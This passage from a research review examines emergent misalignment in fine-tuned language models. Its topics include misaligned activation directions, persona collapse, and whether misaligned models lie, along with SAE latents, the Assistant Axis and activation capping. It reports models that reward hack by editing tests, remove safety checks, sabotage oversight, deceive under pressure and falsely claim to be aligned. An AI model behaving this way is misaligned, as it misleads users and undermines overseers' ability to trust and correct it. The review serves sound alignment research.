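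| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

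The high values at the top of the table agree well with what Soligo and colleagues found. The rest of the table suggests that format matters a great deal, since rewriting the medical advice as code lowered the cosine to 0.46. Content matters too, because the rewritten medical dataset is much closer to medical advice than the other rewritten dataset is. The two would be about equally close if format were the only influence.

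Format also changed how much misalignment the data caused. Across the models and datasets in this test, the code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the conversational versions. Wang and colleagues had also found that insecure code misaligned GPT-4o less than bad advice did, but they attributed this to how they had generated the advice, not to anything inherent in code. The rewriting test supports format as the explanation because it keeps the content fixed, although a Python function that returns a taste in music is also an unusual training example.

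The ablation experiment is harder to reconcile with a universal direction. Li and colleagues began with an Olmo model that was trained on bad medical advice and had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

The increase in medical misalignment is surprising because the two directions are almost at right angles, so ablating the code direction should have little effect on it. The code direction might carry something that was helping the medical model behave well, or removing it might have disturbed the model in some less specific way. Ablating several random directions of the same kind would help to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that any misaligned model's direction can repair any other misaligned model, but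 it covers only one pair of models at one layer, so it gives little evidence about how often such transfers increase misalignment.

### Misbehaviour falls with distance from the training data

Li and colleagues think the directions differ because emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, which affects similar prompts more than dissimilar ones. To test this, they collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran each prompt through the original model, before any fine-tuning on bad data, and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token. They also averaged the activations on the training prompts to find the centre of the training data. The distance of a prompt from that centre is

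distance = 1 − cos(activation on the prompt, centre of the training data)

They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Prompts that had started out closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning on bad data, so the pattern comes from the training.

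The correlation across individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which smooths out much of the noise. For the advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which give a model more room to misbehave, also tended to lie closer to the training data. Insecure code did not show this pattern, but its correlation with distance was still strong.

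In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how well a fine-tuned model would behave on each question. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. The datasets did not all misalign the model on the same questions, so they conclude that the original model alone does not determine the outcome.

Similarity between prompts can cause misbehaviour even when the training data contain nothing bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on examples where selecting by sex is appropriate, such as animal breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. The original models already had similar activations for the two kinds of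 question, and training shifted both in similar ways. The trained models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, so this is not emergent misalignment, but it shows that a model can acquire a harmful habit without becoming generally malicious.

### Does distance rule out an evil persona?

If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil persona, the model should behave badly on all sorts of prompts, however far they are from the training data. To test this, Li and colleagues compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to act evil. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answer averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models and −0.08 in the instructed models, even though the instructed models' answers were nearly twice as evil on average. When the researchers instead showed the original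 models eight examples of evil answers, the correlation was 0.43. They conclude that acquiring a general evil persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment.

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Under the evil instruction, the correlation was 0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model had almost the same correlation as the instructed one, −0.65, so the test does not distinguish fine-tuning from playing an evil character in Olmo.

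The comparison is also strongest against a version of the persona account in which the model changes character completely, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues make the milder claim that fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model could already simulate. Such a persona might depend on context and come out more readily on prompts that resemble the bad training data. Misbehaviour would then fall with distance from that data, as Li and colleagues observed. The GPT-4.1 model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on educational insecure code behaved much like this.

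### Misalignment as a loss of distinct characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, making the characters cruder and less stable. In the usual persona account, the model only shifts toward a worse character and can still play every character it could before. Costa and Vicente say the shift and the damage can happen together.

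To test the idea, they asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model rated 30 items from 0 to 5, ten times per role. They compared the original versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models with copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code.

After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings more often. GPT-4o's share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. It still answered a simple look-up task in the same format perfectly, so it had not just lost the ability to follow the instructions. The models also became less consistent when playing the same person repeatedly. Consistency, which Costa and Vicente measure as the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers, fell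 by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Most of this loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on code of either kind, whereas the shift to extreme ratings is more specific to the insecure data.

They also looked inside Qwen3-235B. They gave it 1,000 character descriptions, recorded one activation for each and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters occupy:

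participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one of the perpendicular principal directions. The ratio is 10 if the variation is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 if it all lies along one. In the final layer, the insecure-code model's ratio was 10.5% lower than the original model's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point. Each kind of training was run only once, and both runs badly damaged the model's prose, with coherence scores falling from 99 to about 50. The internal evidence for collapse is therefore weak, and the questionnaire results are stronger evidence for it.

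Steering by adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change the participation ratio at that layer, because it moves all the characters by the same amount and preserves the differences between them. If fine-tuning has made the characters less distinct, steering back along the misaligned direction could make the assistant less malicious without making the characters distinct again.

### Do the findings conflict?

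Studies largely agree that misaligned models trained on conversational data share a direction. Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, Haseeb and Tahir, and Li and colleagues all found extensive sharing among models trained on bad advice. They disagree about how far this result extends. Much of the evidence comes from the same three advice datasets, which Turner and colleagues built to be alike in format, so high cosines between the models' directions could reflect a shared way of asking and answering questions as well as a shared kind of misalignment.

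The measurements across formats differ too much to compare directly. Li and colleagues contrasted the misaligned and aligned answers of fine-tuned models, while Nadaf found his overlap between code and advice in a model that had not yet been made misaligned. He also fine-tuned copies on insecure code, but only 1.8% to 5.2% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the supposedly harmless educational version. Models that give misaligned answers so rarely are of little use for finding out what a code-trained model has in common with an advice-trained one.

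Two models can also share an important component and still have nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose three coordinates represent malice, the tone of medical advice and features of code, in that order. If the medical direction is proportional to (1, 3, 0) and the code direction to (1, 0, 3), both contain malice, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Ablating the code direction from an activation of (1, 3, 0) leaves (0.9, 3, −0.3), which retains nine-tenths of the malice.

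The GPT-4o results are consistent with this picture. The toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found was more active in both their insecure-code model and the models trained on bad advice. A sparse autoencoder can isolate a shared component that a difference in means would mix with everything else. But nobody has confirmed that the code-trained Olmo model contains a similar component, and the example above would not by itself explain why ablating the code direction made the medical model so much worse. Applying both methods to the same pair of models would make the question easier to settle.

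Directions from different original models are harder to compare because the models' activations don't share coordinates. A cosine between the directions is meaningless until a researcher has mapped one model's activations onto the other's. Researchers can still compare which training examples contribute most to misalignment in each model. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), rankings of these examples usually have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 between models, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between separate training runs of the same model. For advice about careers and education, some of the correlations between models are negative. Different models therefore seem to learn partly different things from the same data.

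### What this means for the reverse direction

Reversing two directions leaves the angle between them unchanged, because cos(−*u*, −*w*) = cos(*u*, *w*). In the Olmo models, the reversed medical and insecure-code directions are therefore almost at right angles, like the originals. The phrase "the opposite of the misaligned direction" is ambiguous unless one specifies the model's training data and the method used to extract the direction.

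The choice of contrast matters for the same reason. Nadaf contrasted reckless speakers with cautious ones, so the reverse of his contrast is caution, and cautious speakers aren't necessarily honest. Reversing a difference in means has a similar problem, because aligned answers may have disclaimers in common as well as honesty, or instead of it.

If reversing an advice-trained model's direction makes the model more honest, researchers should therefore repeat the test on a model trained on insecure code before calling the result general. A component shared by both kinds of model would be a better candidate for a general honest counterpart, but researchers would first have to separate it from the parts specific to advice or code.

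## Is the misaligned persona a dishonest one?

A model can be malicious without lying. Suppose a user asks for a quick way to make money, and the model recommends robbing a bank and adds that it doesn't care who gets hurt. Nothing in that answer contradicts what the model believes. Now suppose a second model tells a patient that a dangerous mix of drugs is safe, although it gives the correct warning when asked about the mix directly. The second model is lying, even if it sounds kind. Misaligned models give both kinds of answers, so reversing a direction for open malice may do little to reduce the lying.

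If *v* is the misaligned direction and *d* is a direction for dishonesty, steering along *v* has this effect on the activation's component along *d*:

(*h* + α*v*) · *d* = *h · d* + α(*v · d*)

If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, steering at α = −10 lowers the dishonesty component by 3. If they are at right angles, *v · d* is zero, and steering away from malice does not change the dishonesty component at that layer. Later layers could still mix the two, so researchers also have to look at how steered and fine-tuned models behave.

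### What the toxic persona latent changes

Wang and colleagues' misalignment profiles for GPT-4o score several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less factually correct, whereas steering with the latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. On this evidence, the toxic persona is more like someone who does wrong openly than someone who lies.

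However, factual errors measure accuracy rather than honesty. A model that makes more of them may be lying, or it may be failing to recall the facts. Sarcasm is especially hard to classify because a sarcastic speaker says false things and expects the listener to notice. The profiles suggest that malice and falsehood can occur separately inside GPT-4o, but they don't show whether either latent makes the model contradict its own beliefs.

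The fine-tuned models had mixed profiles that matched no single latent. The model trained on insecure code was notably less likely than the others to give incorrect answers. When it misbehaved, it tended to talk about wanting control or violating people's privacy, whereas the advice-trained models tended to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts than models trained on obviously wrong advice. Turning down the toxic persona would therefore probably help some models more than others, and might leave many wrong answers in place.

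### Deception without open malice

The clearest case of dishonesty without malice comes from models that learned to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by editing the tests a program is supposed to pass. Wang and colleagues studied the GPT-4o model trained on examples of such cheating, as well as a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because a weak grader failed to catch it. By the end of training, the second model cheated about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

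Like the cheating GPT-4o, the o3-mini models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions. Wang and colleagues also asked each model questions that required missing tools, asked it about events after its training data ended, and gave it the chance to remove safety checks that were getting in the way of its objective. The cheating GPT-4o did substantially worse than its baseline on all three tests, and the cheating o3-mini did worse on the tests with missing tools and safety checks.

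The toxic persona latent was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its baseline, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Steering GPT-4o with this latent made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but not claim answers from missing tools. Steering with the latent for characters who lie to one another increased all three behaviors. An active toxic persona latent can therefore be a useful warning sign in a deceptive model, even if it doesn't cause every deception.

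Wang and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary and considered only the 100 latents whose activity had risen most. Their tests also don't establish what the model believed. A model that invents an answer it would have had to look up is claiming knowledge it lacks, which is different from denying something it knows.

### Dishonesty after training on bad data

MASK checks statements against the model's own beliefs, so it comes closer to measuring lies. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues found that training on bad data lowers the MASK honesty score. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on code, mathematics or medical questions, using correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions of each dataset, and tested the resulting models under three of MASK's forms of pressure.

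On examples that give the model private facts and a reason to misreport them, the honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. For medicine, the corresponding scores were 55.1 and 38.0. On requests to write disinformation, the score was 71.2 after training on correct code and 36.8 after training on insecure code, but training on wrong mathematics did not lower honesty on these requests.

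Lost knowledge can't easily explain the drop on private facts, because the prompt supplies the facts. The disinformation result is harder to interpret, because MASK scores refusals to write disinformation as honest. The score would therefore also fall if training on insecure code simply made the model refuse less often.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The benchmark counts an answer as deceptive if the reasoning matches the model's belief but the final answer contradicts that belief. The original Llama model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases.

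| Subject of the training data | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |

These results are weaker evidence than the MASK results. Judging from the percentages, each model was tested on only about 180 scenarios, so gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gap between the models trained on correct and severely wrong medical answers is probably real, but the model trained on severely insecure code was no more deceptive than the original model.

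Very little bad data may be enough to make a model less honest. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into an ordinary instruction-following dataset, with one bad example for every hundred good ones. The honesty score on private facts fell by about a quarter of its original value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 8% in the Llama model. At ratios from 5% to 20%, scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed, so the models had not simply become less capable. In GPT-4o, open misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice was wrong. The two experiments used different models and tests, but together they suggest that a model could become less honest well before the usual questions reveal any misalignment.

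### Does deception rise with other misbehaviour?

Domingues and colleagues measured deception alongside seven other behaviours, so their results show whether it rises and falls with the rest. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − original rate) / (1 − original rate)

The table gives the average shift after training on bad data and after training on the harmless version of the same data, followed by the plain increase in percentage points after training on bad data.

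| Behaviour | Shift, bad data | Shift, harmless data | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 21 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 | 19 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 21 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.23 | 0.00 | 23 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 21 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 16 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 11 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 | 5 |

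By the normalised measure, deception changes far more than anything else and shifts most in nine of the thirteen datasets. Much of this lead comes from the formula, because the original models already deceived in 40% to 70% of cases, which leaves little room for an increase and makes any increase look large. In percentage points, deception rises about as much as discrimination or abuse and slightly less than hostility to humans.

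Undoing the effect of fine-tuning would nearly eliminate hostility to humans, which is almost absent from the original models. It would not eliminate deception, because the original models already deceive under pressure about half the time. This matters for the search for an honest counterpart, since a direction that captures only what fine-tuning changed may miss whatever produces that earlier deception.

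The eight behaviours mostly rise together. After subtracting each dataset's average, Domingues and colleagues found that a single component explained 77.5% of the variation, with all eight behaviours contributing in the same direction. A second component, consisting mainly of deception, explained another 9.8%. Deception had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the overall shift, compared with 0.74 to 0.92 for six of the other behaviours and 0.59 for help with weapons of mass destruction. In an extreme case, Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.425 in deception but changed little overall.

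The shared component describes the models' behaviour, not a single direction inside them. Because the calculation removes the differences between datasets, the component largely reflects that some models change a lot on everything and others hardly change at all. Two separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern if both were stronger in the more susceptible models.

The deception score could also count sincere mistakes as deception. Its 400 questions come from MASK, but the judge compares each answer with the truth rather than with the model's own belief. Half the questions concern well-known facts and half concern facts stated in the prompt, so the original models probably knew the truth in most cases, but fine-tuning may have changed a model's beliefs about the well-known facts. The score shifted by similar amounts on the two halves, 0.45 and 0.40, which suggests that sincere mistakes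 account for at most a small part of the total.

### Do misaligned models describe themselves truthfully?

An honest misaligned persona would admit to being misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether six misaligned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would do so. They showed each copy 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned system, and asked which system it resembled more. They also asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

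The copies trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, and gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. The other three always chose the aligned description, even though the insecure-code copy gave harmful answers to 65% of the questions, the legal-advice copy to 92% and the security-advice copy to 97%. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the second inverted personas. The copies of Llama 3.1 70B split the same way, but less sharply. Its financial, sports and medical copies chose the misaligned description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time, while the other three chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time.

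Another test paired each model's own answer with an alternative and asked the model which it would be more likely to give. The financial copy of Qwen picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code copy picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The alternative was always harmful when the real answer was harmless, and vice versa, so a model could get a result like the second by always picking the harmless option, without recognising its own answer. The test confirms that the two groups identify with opposite kinds of answer, but it gives little evidence that either can recognise its own work or that it can't.

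The inverted models' claims are false, but they may not be lies. To lie about being misaligned, a model would have to represent itself as misaligned and say otherwise. Training may have changed how these models answer users without changing how they represent themselves. Preliminary measurements of activations fit this idea. Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that predicted harmful behaviour and another that predicted how a model rated itself, and the two were nearly at right angles in every model. However, the inverted models' self-descriptions had shifted partway. They rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

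The coherent models' admissions are also weaker evidence of honesty than they seem because, as Weckauff and colleagues point out, a model playing a villain would call itself one whether or not it had access to its own workings.

The researchers don't know what separates the two groups. It may be the way the datasets were written, since Turner and colleagues built all three that produced coherent personas, while the other three came from two other projects. The split is not between code and conversation, since legal and security advice are both conversational. A developer who checked for misalignment by asking the model would have missed half of these cases.

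### Do the model's beliefs change?

A misaligned model that denies a historical atrocity might still represent the denial as false, or it might now represent it as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to tell these apart with truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A statement's position along that direction is its score. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

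They then compared misaligned copies of three models with the originals on false statements in thirteen categories. Statements that denied atrocities or praised the people behind them moved furthest toward the true end. They moved by 0.28 in Llama 3.3 70B, a little over a quarter of the distance from false to true, and by 0.15 in Qwen3 8B. Neutral statements hardly moved. The training data were bad medical advice, so the shift extended far beyond the subject of the training. A copy of Qwen2.5 14B trained on insecure code showed a similar shift.

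Role-play had a much smaller effect. Sturgeon and colleagues trained 15 versions of Llama, each on 300 answers in the voice of a different historical figure or period type. These models stayed in character and asserted outdated ideas, such as the Darwin-era belief that light travels through an ether, but those false statements moved only 0.05 toward the true end. The gap remained when character training used as many examples as the bad medical advice.

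The models also differed in a similar way in their behaviour. The researchers put a false statement into each model's side of a conversation, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Misaligned Llama stood by the statement 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-play models. It also reasoned from the false statement when answering 82% of follow-up questions, compared with 35% for the role-play models. Stubbornness alone does not explain these results, because misaligned Llama defended true statements only 35% of the time.

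A more intensive form of character training distils a written description of a character into the model, then trains the model on the character's reflections about itself. Llama models trained this way defended their characters' false beliefs 62% of the time, but their probe scores rose by only 0.12. A model can evidently defend a claim firmly without a large change in what the probe measures.

The probe might also be partly measuring how likely the model is to produce a statement, rather than whether the model believes it. Fine-tuning makes hateful statements more likely to appear in the model's output, so such a probe would give them higher scores. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. However, in some categories the misaligned models' behaviour changed a great deal while the probe scores barely moved, which is evidence against likelihood being the full explanation.

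Fine-tuning also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, the probe trained on the misaligned copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the probe trained on the original. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, though the original probe gave shifts at least as large. An honesty or truth direction from a healthy model may not represent the same thing in a misaligned one, so it is worth checking this before using the direction to repair the misaligned model.

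If a misaligned model's beliefs do change, some of its falsehoods are sincere. MASK would not count these as lies, because the model would give the same wrong answer with or without pressure. The drops in honesty that Hu and colleagues measured are therefore in addition to any change in belief. Steering toward honesty could not correct a sincere falsehood, and might make the model state it more readily.

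### How much of emergent misalignment is dishonesty?

No experiment has measured what share of emergent misalignment is dishonesty, and the share clearly depends on the model and the training data. In the open models that Domingues and colleagues tested, dishonesty is probably one of the larger parts, about as large as hostility or discrimination. It is also one of the parts that the usual misalignment rate predicts worst. In Gemma-4-31B, dishonesty makes up most of the change, whereas the toxic persona that OpenAI isolated in GPT-4o seems to be mainly about open malice.

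Reversing a misaligned direction is therefore unlikely to be enough to make a model honest. Directions extracted from openly malicious answers may contain some dishonesty, since malice and dishonesty often increase together, and steering against them could remove some lies. But the cheating models deceived without open malice, and the original models lied under pressure before they were fine-tuned on bad data. A direction that made a model broadly honest would have to reduce both of these kinds of deception.

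## What lies opposite the misaligned direction?

An honest counterpart to the misaligned direction would have to reduce lying as well as open malice. Researchers can look for one in three ways. They can reverse the misaligned direction, or they can find SAE latents that become less active during fine-tuning that causes misalignment and increase their activation. They can also look outside emergent misalignment and take the difference between a model's mean activations on honest and dishonest answers. Each of these could be called "the opposite of misalignment", but they may not point the same way.

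### A worked example

Suppose answers differ at some layer in only two ways, which we write as a pair (how active a toxic persona is, how strongly the model reports what it believes). Say aligned answers average (0, 3) and misaligned answers average (4, 0). Subtracting the aligned average from the misaligned one gives (4, −3), which has length 5, so the misaligned direction is the unit vector *v* = (0.8, −0.6). An answer at (0, 0) is a lie told with no toxic persona active.

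| Intervention | Misaligned answer (4, 0) | Calm lie (0, 0) | Aligned answer (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 5*v* | (0, 3) | (−4, 3) | (−4, 6) |
| Ablate *v* | (1.44, 1.92) | (0, 0) | (1.44, 1.92) |
| Set toxic persona to zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Add 3 to honest report | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |

Subtracting five units of *v* corrects the average misaligned answer exactly, because *v* runs from one mean to the other. Removing only the toxic persona makes the answer polite but not honest.

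The calm lie is harder to fix. It has no component along *v*, so ablation leaves it unchanged. Subtraction restores the honest report, but it also pushes the toxic persona to −4, outside the range of 0 to 4 between the two means. None of the answers used to find *v* came from that region, so they don't show how the model would behave there. It might be incoherent or unusually kind.

Ablation also harms the aligned answer, which has a component of −1.8 along *v*. Setting that component to zero moves the answer toward the misaligned mean.

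In this example the honesty direction is (0, 1). Adding three units of it turns the calm lie into an honest answer, but it turns the misaligned answer into (4, 3), in which a villain truthfully tells the user what harm it intends. The honesty direction has a cosine of 0.6 with *v* reversed, and the two partly overlap only because the misaligned answers here are also less honest. If the misaligned mean had been (4, 3), *v* would have been (1, 0), and reversing it would not have affected honesty. GPT-4o's toxic persona, which seems to be mainly about open malice, may be closer to that case.

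Real directions can also reflect the content or style of the answers, so Haseeb and Tahir use theirs only to trace which parts of the model matter, not as a direct measure of misalignment.

### Why a reversed latent may stand for nothing

A difference in means at least has aligned answers at its negative end. An SAE latent isn't guaranteed to have a meaningful opposite, because its activation is never negative. The toxic persona latent can be inactive or active to some degree, but none of its values represents "the opposite of toxic".

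Suppose the latent's activity on some token is 3. Subtracting three units of its direction roughly turns it off. Subtracting ten moves the activation seven units past that point, where the autoencoder can represent it only with other latents. Kindness might have its own latent, but that latent's direction could be at almost any angle to the toxic one. Wang and colleagues re-aligned models by steering negatively with misaligned latents, but they may only have been turning those latents off, so their success is weak evidence that anything honest lies further in the negative direction.

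Latents whose activation falls during fine-tuning avoid this problem because researchers steer with them in the positive direction. They can read the text that activates a latent to get an idea of what turning it up will do.

### The latents that fall during fine-tuning

In December 2025, OpenAI examined these latents in GPT-4o by repeating its earlier search, this time with the 1,000 latents that fell the most. Negative numbers give the rank, so latent #−66 had the 66th-largest fall. OpenAI then steered the misaligned models positively with each latent, at the same strength as in the first round of the earlier search.

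Several of the latents re-aligned the models, and the table lists the ten that did so most strongly. The right-hand column gives some of the tokens whose output vectors lie closest to each latent's direction, a rough clue to what the latent promotes.

| Latent | Text that activates it most | Closest tokens include |
|---|---|---|
| #−1 | Instructional and consumer explanations | Generally, Suggestions, Depends |
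| #−66 | Sad news and deep remorse | tragic, sadly, unfortunately |
| #−348 | Answer labels in question-and-answer text | Answer, reply, Consensus |
| #−278 | The start of an answer in such text | No clear theme |
| #−75 | Quotes in news and official announcements | resilient, reflective, neutral |
| #−505 | Directive advice and recommendations | responsibly, respectfully, thoughtfully |
| #−135 | Risk assessment, evidence-based advice | reportedly, allegedly, purported |
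| #−950 | Personal takes on changing one's lifestyle | dignity, ethical, realism |
| #−860 | Sympathetic anecdotes with tips | Suggestions, temporary |
| #−249 | Legal, financial and regulatory jargon | unidentified, tracking |

Most of these latents concern answering questions or giving advice, which is what OpenAI trained the chat model to do. None is a latent for honesty. The closest is probably #−135, which activates on evidence-based advice and promotes words that careful writers use for unconfirmed claims.

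Latent #−1's activation fell the most, and the latent re-aligned the models most strongly. Turning it up reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas every other re-aligning latent made answers less coherent. It ranked first by its fall in activation before any steering, so its steering result is less likely to be exaggerated by picking the best of 1,000 latents.

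OpenAI calls latent #−1 the "assistant persona" latent for several reasons. In chats, it is most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is also the most active latent. It also responds slightly to "ChatGPT" in the system prompt and to "you" in the user's message. When GPT-4o answers the same questions as the assistant and as a user, the latent ranks ninth among those that are more active in the assistant's answers. GPT-5, comparing the steered outputs, described answers with the latent turned up as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and answers with it turned down as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

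### Drivers and protective features

Turning up the misaligned persona latents misaligns an aligned model, and turning them down re-aligns a misaligned one. The best re-aligning latents repair a misaligned model when turned up, but turning many of them down in the original GPT-4o produces little misalignment.

OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona latents cause misbehaviour, while the falling latents protect against it. On this reading, strengthening the falling latents can stop a misaligned model from misbehaving, but weakening them isn't enough to make a well-behaved model misbehave. Bad fine-tuning would then both strengthen the misaligned persona latents and weaken the protective ones, and a developer could respond to either change.

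The steering results are better evidence for the asymmetry than for the word "protective". A large push toward the assistant persona may replace whatever character the model was playing, even if no latent was suppressing misbehaviour beforehand. OpenAI also used only one steering strength for this test, and the asymmetry might look different at others. OpenAI speculates that training a model into any new persona suppresses the default one. If so, the assistant persona latent would also fall in a model trained to talk like a pirate, so a fall would not specifically indicate malice.

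### The Assistant Axis

Results from other models support the idea that the assistant's opposite is broader than malice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions in character. They used a judge model to filter out answers that did not fit the role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

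The largest difference was much the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant sat almost at the professional extreme. On a scale where the most extreme roles stand at 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean over the role-played characters

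At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine above 0.71 with the largest difference they had found between roles.

Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities. Qwen invented human biographies, including a birthplace and years of experience, while Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical under strong steering. Jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often. Turning down OpenAI's latent had made GPT-4o whimsical, so the two results agree well even though the models and methods differed.

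The axis therefore measures how far a model is from its default character, but not whether the new character is good or bad. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. Across many roles in Qwen, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). But models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

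This makes the assistant a useful place to return a model to, even though its opposite is not evil. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which acts only when the model has drifted:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h · v* − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a floor on *h · v*. If τ is 5 and *h · v* is 2, the formula adds 3*v* to *h*, which raises *h · v* to 5. If *h · v* is 7, nothing changes. They set τ near the assistant's typical value and applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

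Without capping, jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the result might be somewhat weaker on new tests. They also studied only ordinary models under pressure from prompts, not models fine-tuned on bad data.

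Capping avoids the overshoot in the worked example because it never pushes an activation past the floor. But it does nothing to a model that lies calmly while fully in character as the assistant, because the activation's component along the axis is already at or above the floor.

### A missing assistant or an added villain?

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the misaligned direction and the Assistant Axis share a good deal but are far from identical. Nadaf extracted a persona subspace by contrasting reckless with cautious speakers and found that it overlapped the assistant direction at a mean cosine of 0.565 over three layers, an angle of about 56 degrees. If emergent misalignment were just the loss of the assistant persona, the two directions would be nearly the same.

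In Nadaf's main experiment, removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning had reduced the misalignment rate to zero. Because the subspace overlaps with the assistant direction, the removal might have worked by disrupting assistant behaviour in general. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment after taking the assistant direction out of the vectors he was removing. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without any intervention. Removing only the rest of the subspace is therefore enough to prevent misalignment. This experiment did not test the effect of removing only the shared part.

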